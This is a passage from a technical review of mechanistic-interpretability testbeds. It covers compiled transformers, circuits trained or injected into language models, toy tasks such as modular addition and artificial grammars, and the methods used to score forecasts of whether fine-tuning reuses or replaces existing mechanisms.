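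Plain IIT did slightly better on both tests, with a distance of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. The extra constraint may make the models slightly less realistic, though the team consider the differences too small for a firm conclusion. All the models in these comparisons had Tracr's original architecture, so the results don't cover the spare heads in the released versions.

Both tests are run on finished models, so neither measures how the models change under further training. Two models with similar weight distributions could respond very differently to the same new data. A more relevant test would fine-tune a strict model and a natural model on the same new task, then compare how fast they learn it and how well they retain the old task. This test wouldn't require knowing the natural model's circuit.

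### Fewer distinct circuits than models

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to enlarge *InterpBench* because they needed many labelled circuits to train a circuit-finding network. They took 30 programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs that had already supplied 59 of the benchmark's models, and applied the same SIIT procedure. They then reloaded each trained model and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. Of the 30 candidates, 21 failed this check and one didn't compile within the time limit. They added the remaining eight to the benchmark.

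They don't explain the failures. The remaining programs may have been harder than the 59 already used, or training may have needed more adjustment for each task. *InterpBench* had found the method sensitive. In repeated runs on seven tasks, scores after 20 passes through the data had an average standard deviation of 7 to 9 percentage points, with large differences between tasks. Whatever the cause, the programs for which SIIT succeeds are not a random sample. If training works better for simple circuits, forecasts tested on these models would mostly concern simple circuits.

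Tan and colleagues also found that many models in the original benchmark had duplicate circuits. Of the 84 models based on programs, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one released model was defective. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number in a list, such as doubling it, cubing it or testing whether it is prime. Tracr can do this with one MLP, which probably explains much of the duplication. After removing two more models that resembled test cases, they had 33 original models and eight new ones, which they sorted into 23 groups of related cases.

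Treating all 86 models as independent when scoring forecasts would therefore overstate the evidence. The duplicates also show a limit of component-level labels. If a researcher fine-tuned the doubling model to triple numbers, the same MLP might do the calculation before and after. It could have kept its old calculation and added a small correction, or learned a new calculation from scratch, and the benchmark's labels would be the same in both cases.

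### Would these models learn normally?

SIIT removes one problem with fine-tuning a compiled model, because the spare components have ordinary non-zero weights that gradients can reach. But it guarantees the circuit only on the inputs used in training. *InterpBench* notes that components outside the circuit stay constant on those inputs "but not necessarily for the ones outside of it". Fine-tuning usually brings in new kinds of input, and a head that was inactive throughout pretraining may respond to them before any weights have changed. A researcher who later saw that head active could easily credit fine-tuning with a mechanism that was already there. To rule this out, the researcher can first measure the pretrained model's strict accuracy on the fine-tuning inputs, provided that the original program gives a correct answer for them.

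The team also noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, and suggested that training to 100% on both intervention measures might be the reason. If the gradients are small only because the models make no errors on their original task, this need not be a problem, since a new task with different answers would produce larger gradients at the output. But if training also saturated the attention heads, as in a compiled model, the gradients deeper in the network would stay small on any task. The team did not investigate which explanation is right. Comparing each component's gradients on the new task with those of a natural model would help to settle it.

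Tan and colleagues note that the strict models, like Tracr's, still lack the normalisation layers found in language models. Each model also has only one task. In a real language model, a head that plays no part in one behaviour usually takes part in others, and changing it may damage them. Here the components outside the circuit have no other function, so fine-tuning can repurpose them without damaging other behaviours. This could make bypass more common than it would be in a larger model.

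In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used SIIT to train models in which several known circuits share the same MLP. They hoped that the shared MLPs would contain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but did not claim to have shown this. Their trained models are public in a collection called *polysemantic benchmarks*. They also proposed changes to the training method that the *InterpBench* team adopted for their 69 later models.

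Shared components would make a fine-tuning study more informative even if the neurons turned out not to be polysemantic. A researcher could fine-tune a model on one of its tasks and then test it on the others. Performance on those should drop if training overwrites the shared MLP, but not if it builds a bypass elsewhere. In a model with a single task, the researcher would have to look inside the network to tell which had happened.

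### Training a circuit into GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put compiled algorithms into GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model from 2019. They chose three tasks: counting the *x*'s in a string of *x*'s and *y*'s, adding two numbers, and Shuffle-Dyck. In Shuffle-Dyck, the model decides whether each type of bracket balances on its own, so "[(])" counts as balanced.

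They compiled a RASP program for each task and trained GPT-2-large on the sum of three losses. The first penalises wrong answers. The second compares GPT-2's residual stream with that of the compiled model after each of the compiled model's layers:

$$L_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^i_{\text{mapped}},\ h^i_{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model, $h^i_{\text{compiled}}$ is its stream after layer $i$, and $h^i_{\text{mapped}}$ is GPT-2's stream after a learned linear map has reduced it to the same size. The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The third loss penalises changes to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text, so that training preserves its existing abilities.

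The researchers added one intervention after the last matched layer. They kept the part of GPT-2's stream that encodes the program's variables and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example. This pushes the later layers to take the answer from the variables.

On new examples of the training type, the injected models scored 99.9% on Shuffle-Dyck, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. GPT-2's ability to predict unrelated text barely changed. The linear map also let the researchers read the program's variables from the stream, such as the number of opening brackets so far. In the Shuffle-Dyck model, adding noise to the directions that encode the answer reduced accuracy more than adding it to random directions. The researchers did not report that test for the other two tasks.

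They then tested the model on inputs unlike the training data and compared it with a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on the same tasks without the second loss or the intervention.

| Task | New kind of input | Can the compiled program solve it? | Injected model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | Balanced string with its last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Up to three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
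| Shuffle-Dyck | A fourth type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting | Only *x*'s | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Up to three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting | *z* in place of *y* | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Addition | Carrying through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

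The injected Shuffle-Dyck model clearly generalised better than the comparison model, but the counting results are much worse for the method. The compiled program counts *x*'s and ignores everything else, so exchanging *y* for *z* can't affect it. That exchange reduced the injected model's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%, so GPT-2 had not learned the compiled program.

Even the Shuffle-Dyck success is ambiguous. The compiled program has no variable for a fourth type of bracket, yet the injected model was right 99.1% of the time when one appeared. The model must have learned something more general than the program, or at least something different, so the program isn't an exact answer key for this model either.

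The second loss may explain why. It requires the right values to be readable from GPT-2's stream after each layer, but does not constrain how GPT-2 calculates them. SIIT swaps a variable's value and checks that everything downstream responds as the program would. Vergara-Browne and Soto made no such checks during training apart from the one intervention after the last matched layer. They suggest that future work should also copy the program's causal structure. They did not fine-tune the injected models further, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a planted circuit survives fine-tuning.

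### Calculating a circuit into a larger model

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah adds arithmetic circuits, without any training, to two language models from 2026, IBM's Granite 4.2 (about three billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (about four billion). Each model has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, which Sah widens by 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. Sah calculates the weights for a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits. The circuit needs 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of either model.

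Unlike Tracr's models, these hosts normalise the stream. The scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold, so a circuit that relied on fixed values would fail. Sah's circuit therefore carries a reference signal of known size alongside each value. If normalisation multiplies both the value $x$ and the reference $r$ by an unknown factor $\lambda$, their ratio is still $x/r$. A bank of MLP units with exponentially spaced weights approximates the division closely enough for the circuit to recover whole numbers.

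The extra dimensions also affect the host, because normalisation divides the stream by the square root of its average squared entry, and nearly empty dimensions lower that average. Sah compensates by multiplying the host's normalisation weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, where $d$ is the original width and $K$ the number of added dimensions. The factor is about 0.83 for Granite. Without this correction, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell by 19 percentage points in Granite and 54 in Qwen.

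On 1,200 arithmetic problems, the circuit's digits were correct 99.17% of the time in Granite and every time in Qwen. At higher numerical precision, both reached 100%. The first complete number in the model's reply was right 97.1% of the time for Granite and 99.5% for Qwen, compared with 15.7% and 47.3% for the original models. Granite's figure is lower partly because the model sometimes keeps writing digits after the circuit has finished. The circuit stayed inactive on all 10,534 prompts outside its domain, and the models' scores on general tests hardly changed.

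Here the planted mechanism is exact and Sah knows it in full, but Sah doesn't fine-tune the altered models in the main experiments. As a comparison, Sah fine-tunes the original models on 12,800 arithmetic examples by training a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned models reached 42.2% and 61.7%.

The design suggests what further training might do. On ordinary text the circuit's gates output exactly zero, so the weights behind them would get no gradient, and fine-tuning on such text should leave most of the circuit unchanged. On arithmetic problems the circuit is active. The weights that would let the host's layers read from it start at zero, but they feed units that already affect the output, so they could receive gradients and grow. These weights exist only in the version that stores the full enlarged matrices, not in the one that saves memory by storing the circuit separately.

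### Can an isolated circuit stand for a natural one?

Sah's circuit and its host share the input text, the output scores and the normalisation factor. Otherwise, neither reads what the other computes. One of Sah's side experiments shows that the host can misread even correct answers from the circuit. An early version wrote its answers one digit at a time, but Granite normally groups up to three digits into one token. With this version, Granite's score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite had previously got right but now got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct and Granite misread the result. For example, it treated 1245 as something like a version number and continued with "1.2.4.5". Writing the answers in Granite's usual tokens restored the score.

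A natural circuit is much less separate from the rest of its model. *InterpBench* compares an implanted circuit with a natural one on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its small model follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed this model's answer between 48% and 100% of the time, and swapping one outside it changed the answer at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small itself, swapping a component changed the answer on average 2.8% of the time inside the proposed circuit and 0.9% outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. Swapping the first MLP layer, which the earlier researchers had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. GPT-2 may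 spread the task over many redundant components, or the proposed circuit may be incomplete.

Isolation could bias a fine-tuning experiment in two ways. A circuit that shares no dimensions with other abilities is protected from changes to them, so the experiment would probably show less overwriting than would occur in a natural model. The host's layers also can't initially read the circuit's intermediate results, so training may more easily build on the host's own components. The experiment would then show less reuse of the circuit and more bypass.

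The host model may already have its own mechanism for the same task. The original Qwen model solved 47.3% of Sah's problems, so the altered model has both an exact circuit and an unknown, less reliable one. If the model stopped using the exact circuit after fine-tuning, a researcher could establish this from the known weights. It would be harder to tell whether training had built a new mechanism or strengthened Qwen's original one.

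## What is known in advance when a model is trained on an artificial language or toy task?

Researchers can also fix only the data and let training determine the circuit. They write down the rule that generates every example, then train a small transformer on the examples. They know exactly what a perfect model would predict, but not how the trained network arrives at its predictions. To find out, they need the same fallible tools they would use on a language model, though a small network and a fully specified task make this easier.

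### Artificial languages

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for rewriting hidden symbols, called nonterminals, until only visible letters remain. A *probabilistic* context-free grammar (PCFG) also gives each rule a probability. The PCFG below has four rules and starts from the nonterminal S.

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → *a* S *b* | 0.4 |
| S → T | 0.6 |
| T → *c* | 0.7 |
| T → *cc* | 0.3 |

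Using the first rule twice, then the second and third, gives

S → *a*S*b* → *aa*S*bb* → *aa*T*bb* → *aacbb*.

The probability of this string is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0672. The derivation also gives a *parse tree*, which shows that the inner *a* and *b* belong together and that the outer pair encloses them. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) cites the ability of PCFGs to link letters at any distance as a reason to use them to model structured data.

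The grammar determines the right prediction at every point. After *aac*, the next letter is *b* with probability 0.7 and *c* with probability 0.3. After *aacb*, it must be *b*. A network could predict that last *b* by subtracting the number of *b*'s from the number of *a*'s, or by pairing each *b* with an *a* and checking whether an *a* is left over. Both methods are right on every string, so a researcher can't tell from the grammar which one the network uses.

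Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied much harder grammars. The main grammars have seven levels of symbols, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three from the next level down. The strings can be 729 letters long, and a few neighboring letters are often not enough to tell which rule produced them. Checking whether a string fits such a grammar generally takes *dynamic programming*, which solves short stretches first and combines the results. For example, if one stretch can come from symbol B, the next can come from C, and the grammar has a rule A → BC, then the combined stretch can come from A.

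Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with GPT-2's architecture on the strings alone, without the parse trees. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple functions of a model's activations, to predict the nonterminal above each letter at each level. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% on an untrained network. The trained model's attention also followed the parse. After subtracting the effect of distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that positions at the end of one phrase attended most strongly to the end of the neighbouring phrase, a connection that dynamic programming needs to join two stretches.

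This is good evidence that the network encodes the parse, but weaker evidence about the algorithm it uses. A probe can read information that the network never uses, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that there are "exponentially many" ways to implement dynamic programming. One of their comparison models had its attention fixed in advance, with each head averaging over a window of past letters, so it could not attend selectively to the ends of phrases. On the hardest grammar, it matched the true next-letter probabilities more closely than the standard model did, and the probes recovered 93% to 100% of its nonterminals. Two networks can evidently learn the same language and encode the same parse with different attention mechanisms.

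*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) gives a stronger interpretation of the work of Allen-Zhu and Li and others, saying it shows that transformers approximately carry out the inside algorithm, a standard dynamic programming method for PCFGs. It adds that this work does not explain how training produces such an algorithm or how much data that takes.

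The training examples may fit more than one rule, so researchers may not know in advance which one a model will learn. For example, "the keys to the cabinets are" fits both a hierarchical rule, in which the verb agrees with its subject, and a linear rule, in which it agrees with the nearest noun. "The keys to the cabinet are" fits only the hierarchical rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) builds a grammar for each rule. Each grammar generates 180 types of sentence, 120 of which are common to both. A model trained only on the shared types could follow either rule, and a researcher would have to test it on the other types to find out which.

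### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the best-studied simple task whose mechanism is still in dispute. Numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and concluded that it uses rotation, placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. On the clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

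A network has no direct access to angles, only to coordinates, so it needs the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and a similar one for the sine. For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the sine is 0.5, which are the coordinates of 30°. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does this on several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. Removing the five frequencies that define these circles reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

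The identity requires the network to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the *clock* algorithm and described another, the *pizza*, which avoids the multiplication. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses the direction of that point from the centre of the circle. Three sums that all equal 1 show why this works:

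| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling either direction gives 30°. The network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, which its MLP layer computes easily. The pizza has a blind spot, however. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself, as is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are different. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

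$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network that added modulo 59 with attention fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs of numbers. They then trained many networks with varying amounts of ordinary attention. Networks with more attention tended to use the clock, wider networks tended to use the pizza, and the switch between them was sharp. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% of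 those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular arrangements.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the disc of midpoints expected of the pizza. After comparing 703 trained models, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one abstract algorithm in both kinds of network, though the details differ.

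The two published networks still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures. For instance, the distance between the two inputs affects one network's scores much more than the other's. The disagreement is about whether such differences amount to separate algorithms. If fine-tuning moved a network from one type to the other, a researcher using those measures might report a change of algorithm, while one using the geometry of the first layer might report no change.

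### Turning a trained network back into a program

Tracr compiles programs into weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead turn ordinarily trained networks into programs. They first rewrite the whole network in a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The program for a network with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, had 16,201,616 lines.

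Huang and colleagues then prune the program, removing each part that makes little difference to the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations where possible. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, this left a three-line program. It averages over all the letters so far to get each letter's share, and uses those shares as the output scores. A one-layer network trained on the same task reduced to an equivalent program. They count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

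They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150. That ability, called *length generalisation*, largely determined which networks they could decompile:

| Tasks | Best network generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (copying, sorting, counting) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
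| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The programs confirm that a task can have several mechanisms. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats, one that looks up three-letter sequences in an MLP and another that uses only attention. For nested brackets up to four deep, the network weighs opening and closing brackets equally, but at depths of two and twelve it weighs them unequally and uses a more complicated version of the calculation.

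Researchers could decompile a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two programs line by line, which would be a nearly direct test of a forecast about the model's mechanisms. However, different pruning settings can yield different programs for the same network, so some of the differences might come from the decompiler. Fine-tuning on narrow data may also produce a model that fails on longer inputs, and decompilation broke down on such models in these experiments. Researchers could not tell from a failed decompilation whether the old mechanism was gone. The method applies only to small models with GPT-2's architecture, and Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program.

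### Which program will training find?

A forecaster would like to know the likely mechanism without having to train the network first. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, offer a rule of thumb based on RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only operations that transformers learn easily. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

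1. A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. It can do so with a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere.

The conjecture rests on a simple model of learning, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. One task is to count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the model should produce 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program does this by adding one to the latest number until it reaches the end point. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens counted almost perfectly at a length of 100.

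Zhou and colleagues stress that the conjecture is about behaviour, and they don't claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled program. The decompiled networks give some evidence about the weights, since many of those that generalised did contain short programs. But Huang and colleagues kept the networks that generalised best on each task, so their results don't show how often training finds such a program.

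The third condition matters most for fine-tuning. In the earlier letter-counting example, a program that uses only the string's length also fits the fine-tuning data. If that program is shorter than one that counts *b*'s, the conjecture implies that the model is more likely to learn the shortcut. But the conjecture was designed for networks trained from scratch, and a model pretrained to count already contains most of the longer program. A version for fine-tuning would presumably have to measure how much of the existing program must change, and strengthening the old counter could require less change than building the shortcut.

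### Networks with few connections

Researchers can instead make the trained network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding every component outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

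One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

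A successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a neat circuit diagram, because the search for small circuits can mislead. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on models trained on simple stories, mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, which was to complete a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, many searches on one model returned circuits that always failed on a type of sentence the full model got right 81% of the time. The paper attributes these problems to the search rather than to sparse training. The replication also set unused components to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the problems worse.

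Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. Ordinary fine-tuning would fill in the zeros, so researchers would have to keep the limit on non-zero weights during fine-tuning, and the limit itself could affect whether a new mechanism forms. In return, they could follow single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

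### What a training history adds

A compiled model has no training history, so it can't be used to test forecasts that depend on one. With an artificial language or toy task, researchers can change how often each kind of example appears, as Jain and colleagues did with the letters their models learned to count. They can change the order of the material, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* does with copying tasks. They can also change the mixture, as Allen-Zhu and Li did by adding strings with grammatical errors to the pretraining data. Their models developed a "mode switch" between making mistakes and avoiding them, which gives later fine-tuning a new mechanism to reuse.

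Repeating pretraining with different random seeds is particularly useful for testing probabilities. If a forecaster gives reuse a 70% chance, a single fine-tuned model can't show whether 70% was right, but a hundred models pretrained on the same data could. The drawback is that each of the hundred may have learned a different mechanism, and researchers would have to identify it both before and after fine-tuning. The choice of testbed therefore depends on the forecast:

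| Testbed | Forecast it can check | What researchers must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | Whether named variables and their connections stay in use | The mechanism after fine-tuning |
| Network trained to follow a circuit | Whether the assigned heads and MLPs still do the work | How each component computes its part, and the circuit after fine-tuning |
| Artificial language | Whether the old rule still governs answers outside the fine-tuning data, and how pretraining frequency affects this | The circuit before and after |
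| Modular addition | Whether the network keeps the same circles of numbers | Which differences count as a new algorithm |
| Decompiled transformer | Whether the same program steps reappear | That both programs match their networks |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Whether particular neurons and connections stay in use | That the circuit search is reliable before and after |

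## How is a forecast of reuse or replacement scored?

Before researchers can score a forecast, they have to determine what fine-tuning did to the old mechanism. Six kinds of measurement help determine this, and each establishes something different.

| Measurement | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to read an old variable from the activations | The information is present | Whether any later layer uses it |
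| Pruning | Remove a few components and look for the old answers | The old ability survives underneath | Whether it was producing the new answers |
| Ablation | Switch off the old circuit | The new answers depend on those components | Whether they still run the old algorithm |
| Edge overlap | Compare the important connections before and after | The same connections matter | What they compute |
| Interchange intervention | Give an old variable its value from another input | The output responds to that variable as predicted | The role of variables nobody swapped |
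| Reverse fine-tuning | Train on the old task again and time the recovery | The old ability is easy to restore | Whether the model was using it |

### Present but unused

A fine-tuned model can keep computing a variable that none of its later layers read. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the compiled `frac_prevs` model, which outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are *x*, to output the fraction that are not *x*. If training builds a new indicator and bypasses the old one, `is_x`, the first MLP may still write `is_x` to the residual stream, where a probe will recover it perfectly. The probe would succeed even if training had erased `is_x`, because the residual stream also contains the token itself. The probe also couldn't distinguish `is_x` from a new indicator for non-*x* tokens, since each is one minus the other.

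Probes have further weaknesses in ordinary networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both whether information was present in a model and whether the model used it. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, to count black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations of a single patch containing an object with more than 90% accuracy. Yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not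 change the model's answer.

In the middle layers, Huang and Chang found the reverse. Probes recovered the count poorly from such patches, but transplanting one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same object in both. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is gone. This result comes from 20 pairs of images, all run through one trained network.

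Language models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a model chose the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that both a probe and the model used from those that only the probe used. Switching off the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often than switching off the same number of probe-only features.

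Reverse fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues used on their letter counters, also measures persistence. Researchers retrain the fine-tuned model on its original task and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the ability. Fast recovery suggests that much of the old mechanism survived, but it would be almost no evidence of this in the `frac_prevs` example, because even a model with an entirely new indicator could very quickly learn to do the old task by subtracting its answer from one.

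### Swapping a variable

An interchange intervention directly tests whether the fine-tuned model still uses `is_x`. At the last position, the model should output the fraction of tokens that are not *x*, which is 0.25 for *xxax* and 0.75 for *aaax*. The researcher runs the model on *xxax*, the base, but replaces its `is_x` values (1, 1, 0, 1) with those from *aaax*, the source (0, 0, 0, 1). If the model still averages `is_x` and subtracts the result from one, the average falls to 0.25 and the output rises to 0.75. If it uses a new indicator read directly from the tokens, the output stays at 0.25.

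Overwriting can produce the same 0.75 as reuse. Training may change the first MLP so that the old slot marks the non-*x* tokens, and the attention head averages those marks. On *aaax* the slot holds 1, 1, 1, 0, and swapping in those values gives 0.75. Because the original circuit is known, the researcher can also test the model by inserting the values that the *pretrained* model computed on *aaax*.

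| Mechanism after fine-tuning | Answer with the fine-tuned model's own source values | Answer with the pretrained model's source values |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the average of the old `is_x` | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| New indicator, with the old `is_x` idle | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Old slot rewritten to mark non-*x* tokens | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The choice of strings also matters, because with *xaxx* as the source, the swap would give 0.25 under both reuse and replacement and so could not distinguish them.

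Actual answers will often fall between the two predictions, because the model is noisy or uses both mechanisms at once. A researcher can express the result as the share of the predicted change that occurred:

$$r = \frac{y_{\text{swap}} - y_{\text{base}}}{y_{\text{reuse}} - y_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $y_{\text{base}}$ is the answer without a swap, $y_{\text{swap}}$ is the answer with the swap, and $y_{\text{reuse}}$ is the answer that reuse predicts. An answer of 0.65 gives $r = 0.8$.

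The test requires swapping the single variable by itself. In a network trained with SIIT to follow the circuit, researchers know only which MLP computes `is_x`. If fine-tuning put the new indicator in that same MLP, swapping the MLP's whole output would also swap the new indicator and give 0.75, even though the old one was unused.

A swap at the old location can also fail because fine-tuning has moved `is_x` to another direction of the stream. Researchers could then search for the variable by training an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into variables and back. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification in randomly initialized language models.

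Linear maps avoid this problem but can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Fixing the location and the map before fine-tuning seems safest for scoring a forecast. Researchers could then report the results of any later search separately from the score, along with the results of the same search on an untrained network.

### Damage and overlap

Ablation needs a control, because removing enough of any network will hurt its performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared estimated circuits in OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, with random sets of components of matching capacity. Late in training, switching off a large version of the circuit for one multiple-choice task cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while switching off the random set cut it to 38–63%. For a smaller version of the circuit, switching off the random set did just as much damage, so without the control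 the circuit would have seemed more important than it was.

Comparisons of connections are harder to interpret. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 0 on the output. Training might triple the first two, giving 0.6, 0.6 and 0, or replace them with the third, giving 0, 0 and 0.4. In both cases, the absolute changes add up to 0.8.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues measure distance with a rescaled version of this sum, and stability with the rank correlation between circuits estimated from two random fifths of the data. They take a large distance with high stability to mean that the mechanism has moved to new components. But amplified reuse could produce the same combination, since tripling an effect also leaves a stable circuit.

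Counting shared connections separates the two cases, because the overlap is complete in one and zero in the other. On real models, though, the measured overlap varies even when the model hasn't changed. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reran one discovery tool on six language models, using different random samples of two tasks. They divided the number of components common to two circuits by the number found in either. The results averaged between 0.80 and 0.92, so an overlap of 0.85 after fine-tuning would not be evidence of change. Overwriting can also leave the overlap at 1, for example when the old `is_x` slot comes to mark non-*x* tokens.

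### How well do discovery tools find a known circuit?

Researchers usually need a tool to find the circuits they compare before and after fine-tuning, and they can test such tools on models whose circuits are known. *InterpBench* tested five tools on its 16 main models. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model the task doesn't need, with one version for components and another for connections. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a refined version averages those gradients over several points between two inputs.

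The team varied how strict each tool was and calculated the area under its ROC curve. This area is roughly the chance that the tool ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. They compared the tools' areas across the 16 models.

| Tool compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC has the larger area | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
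| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

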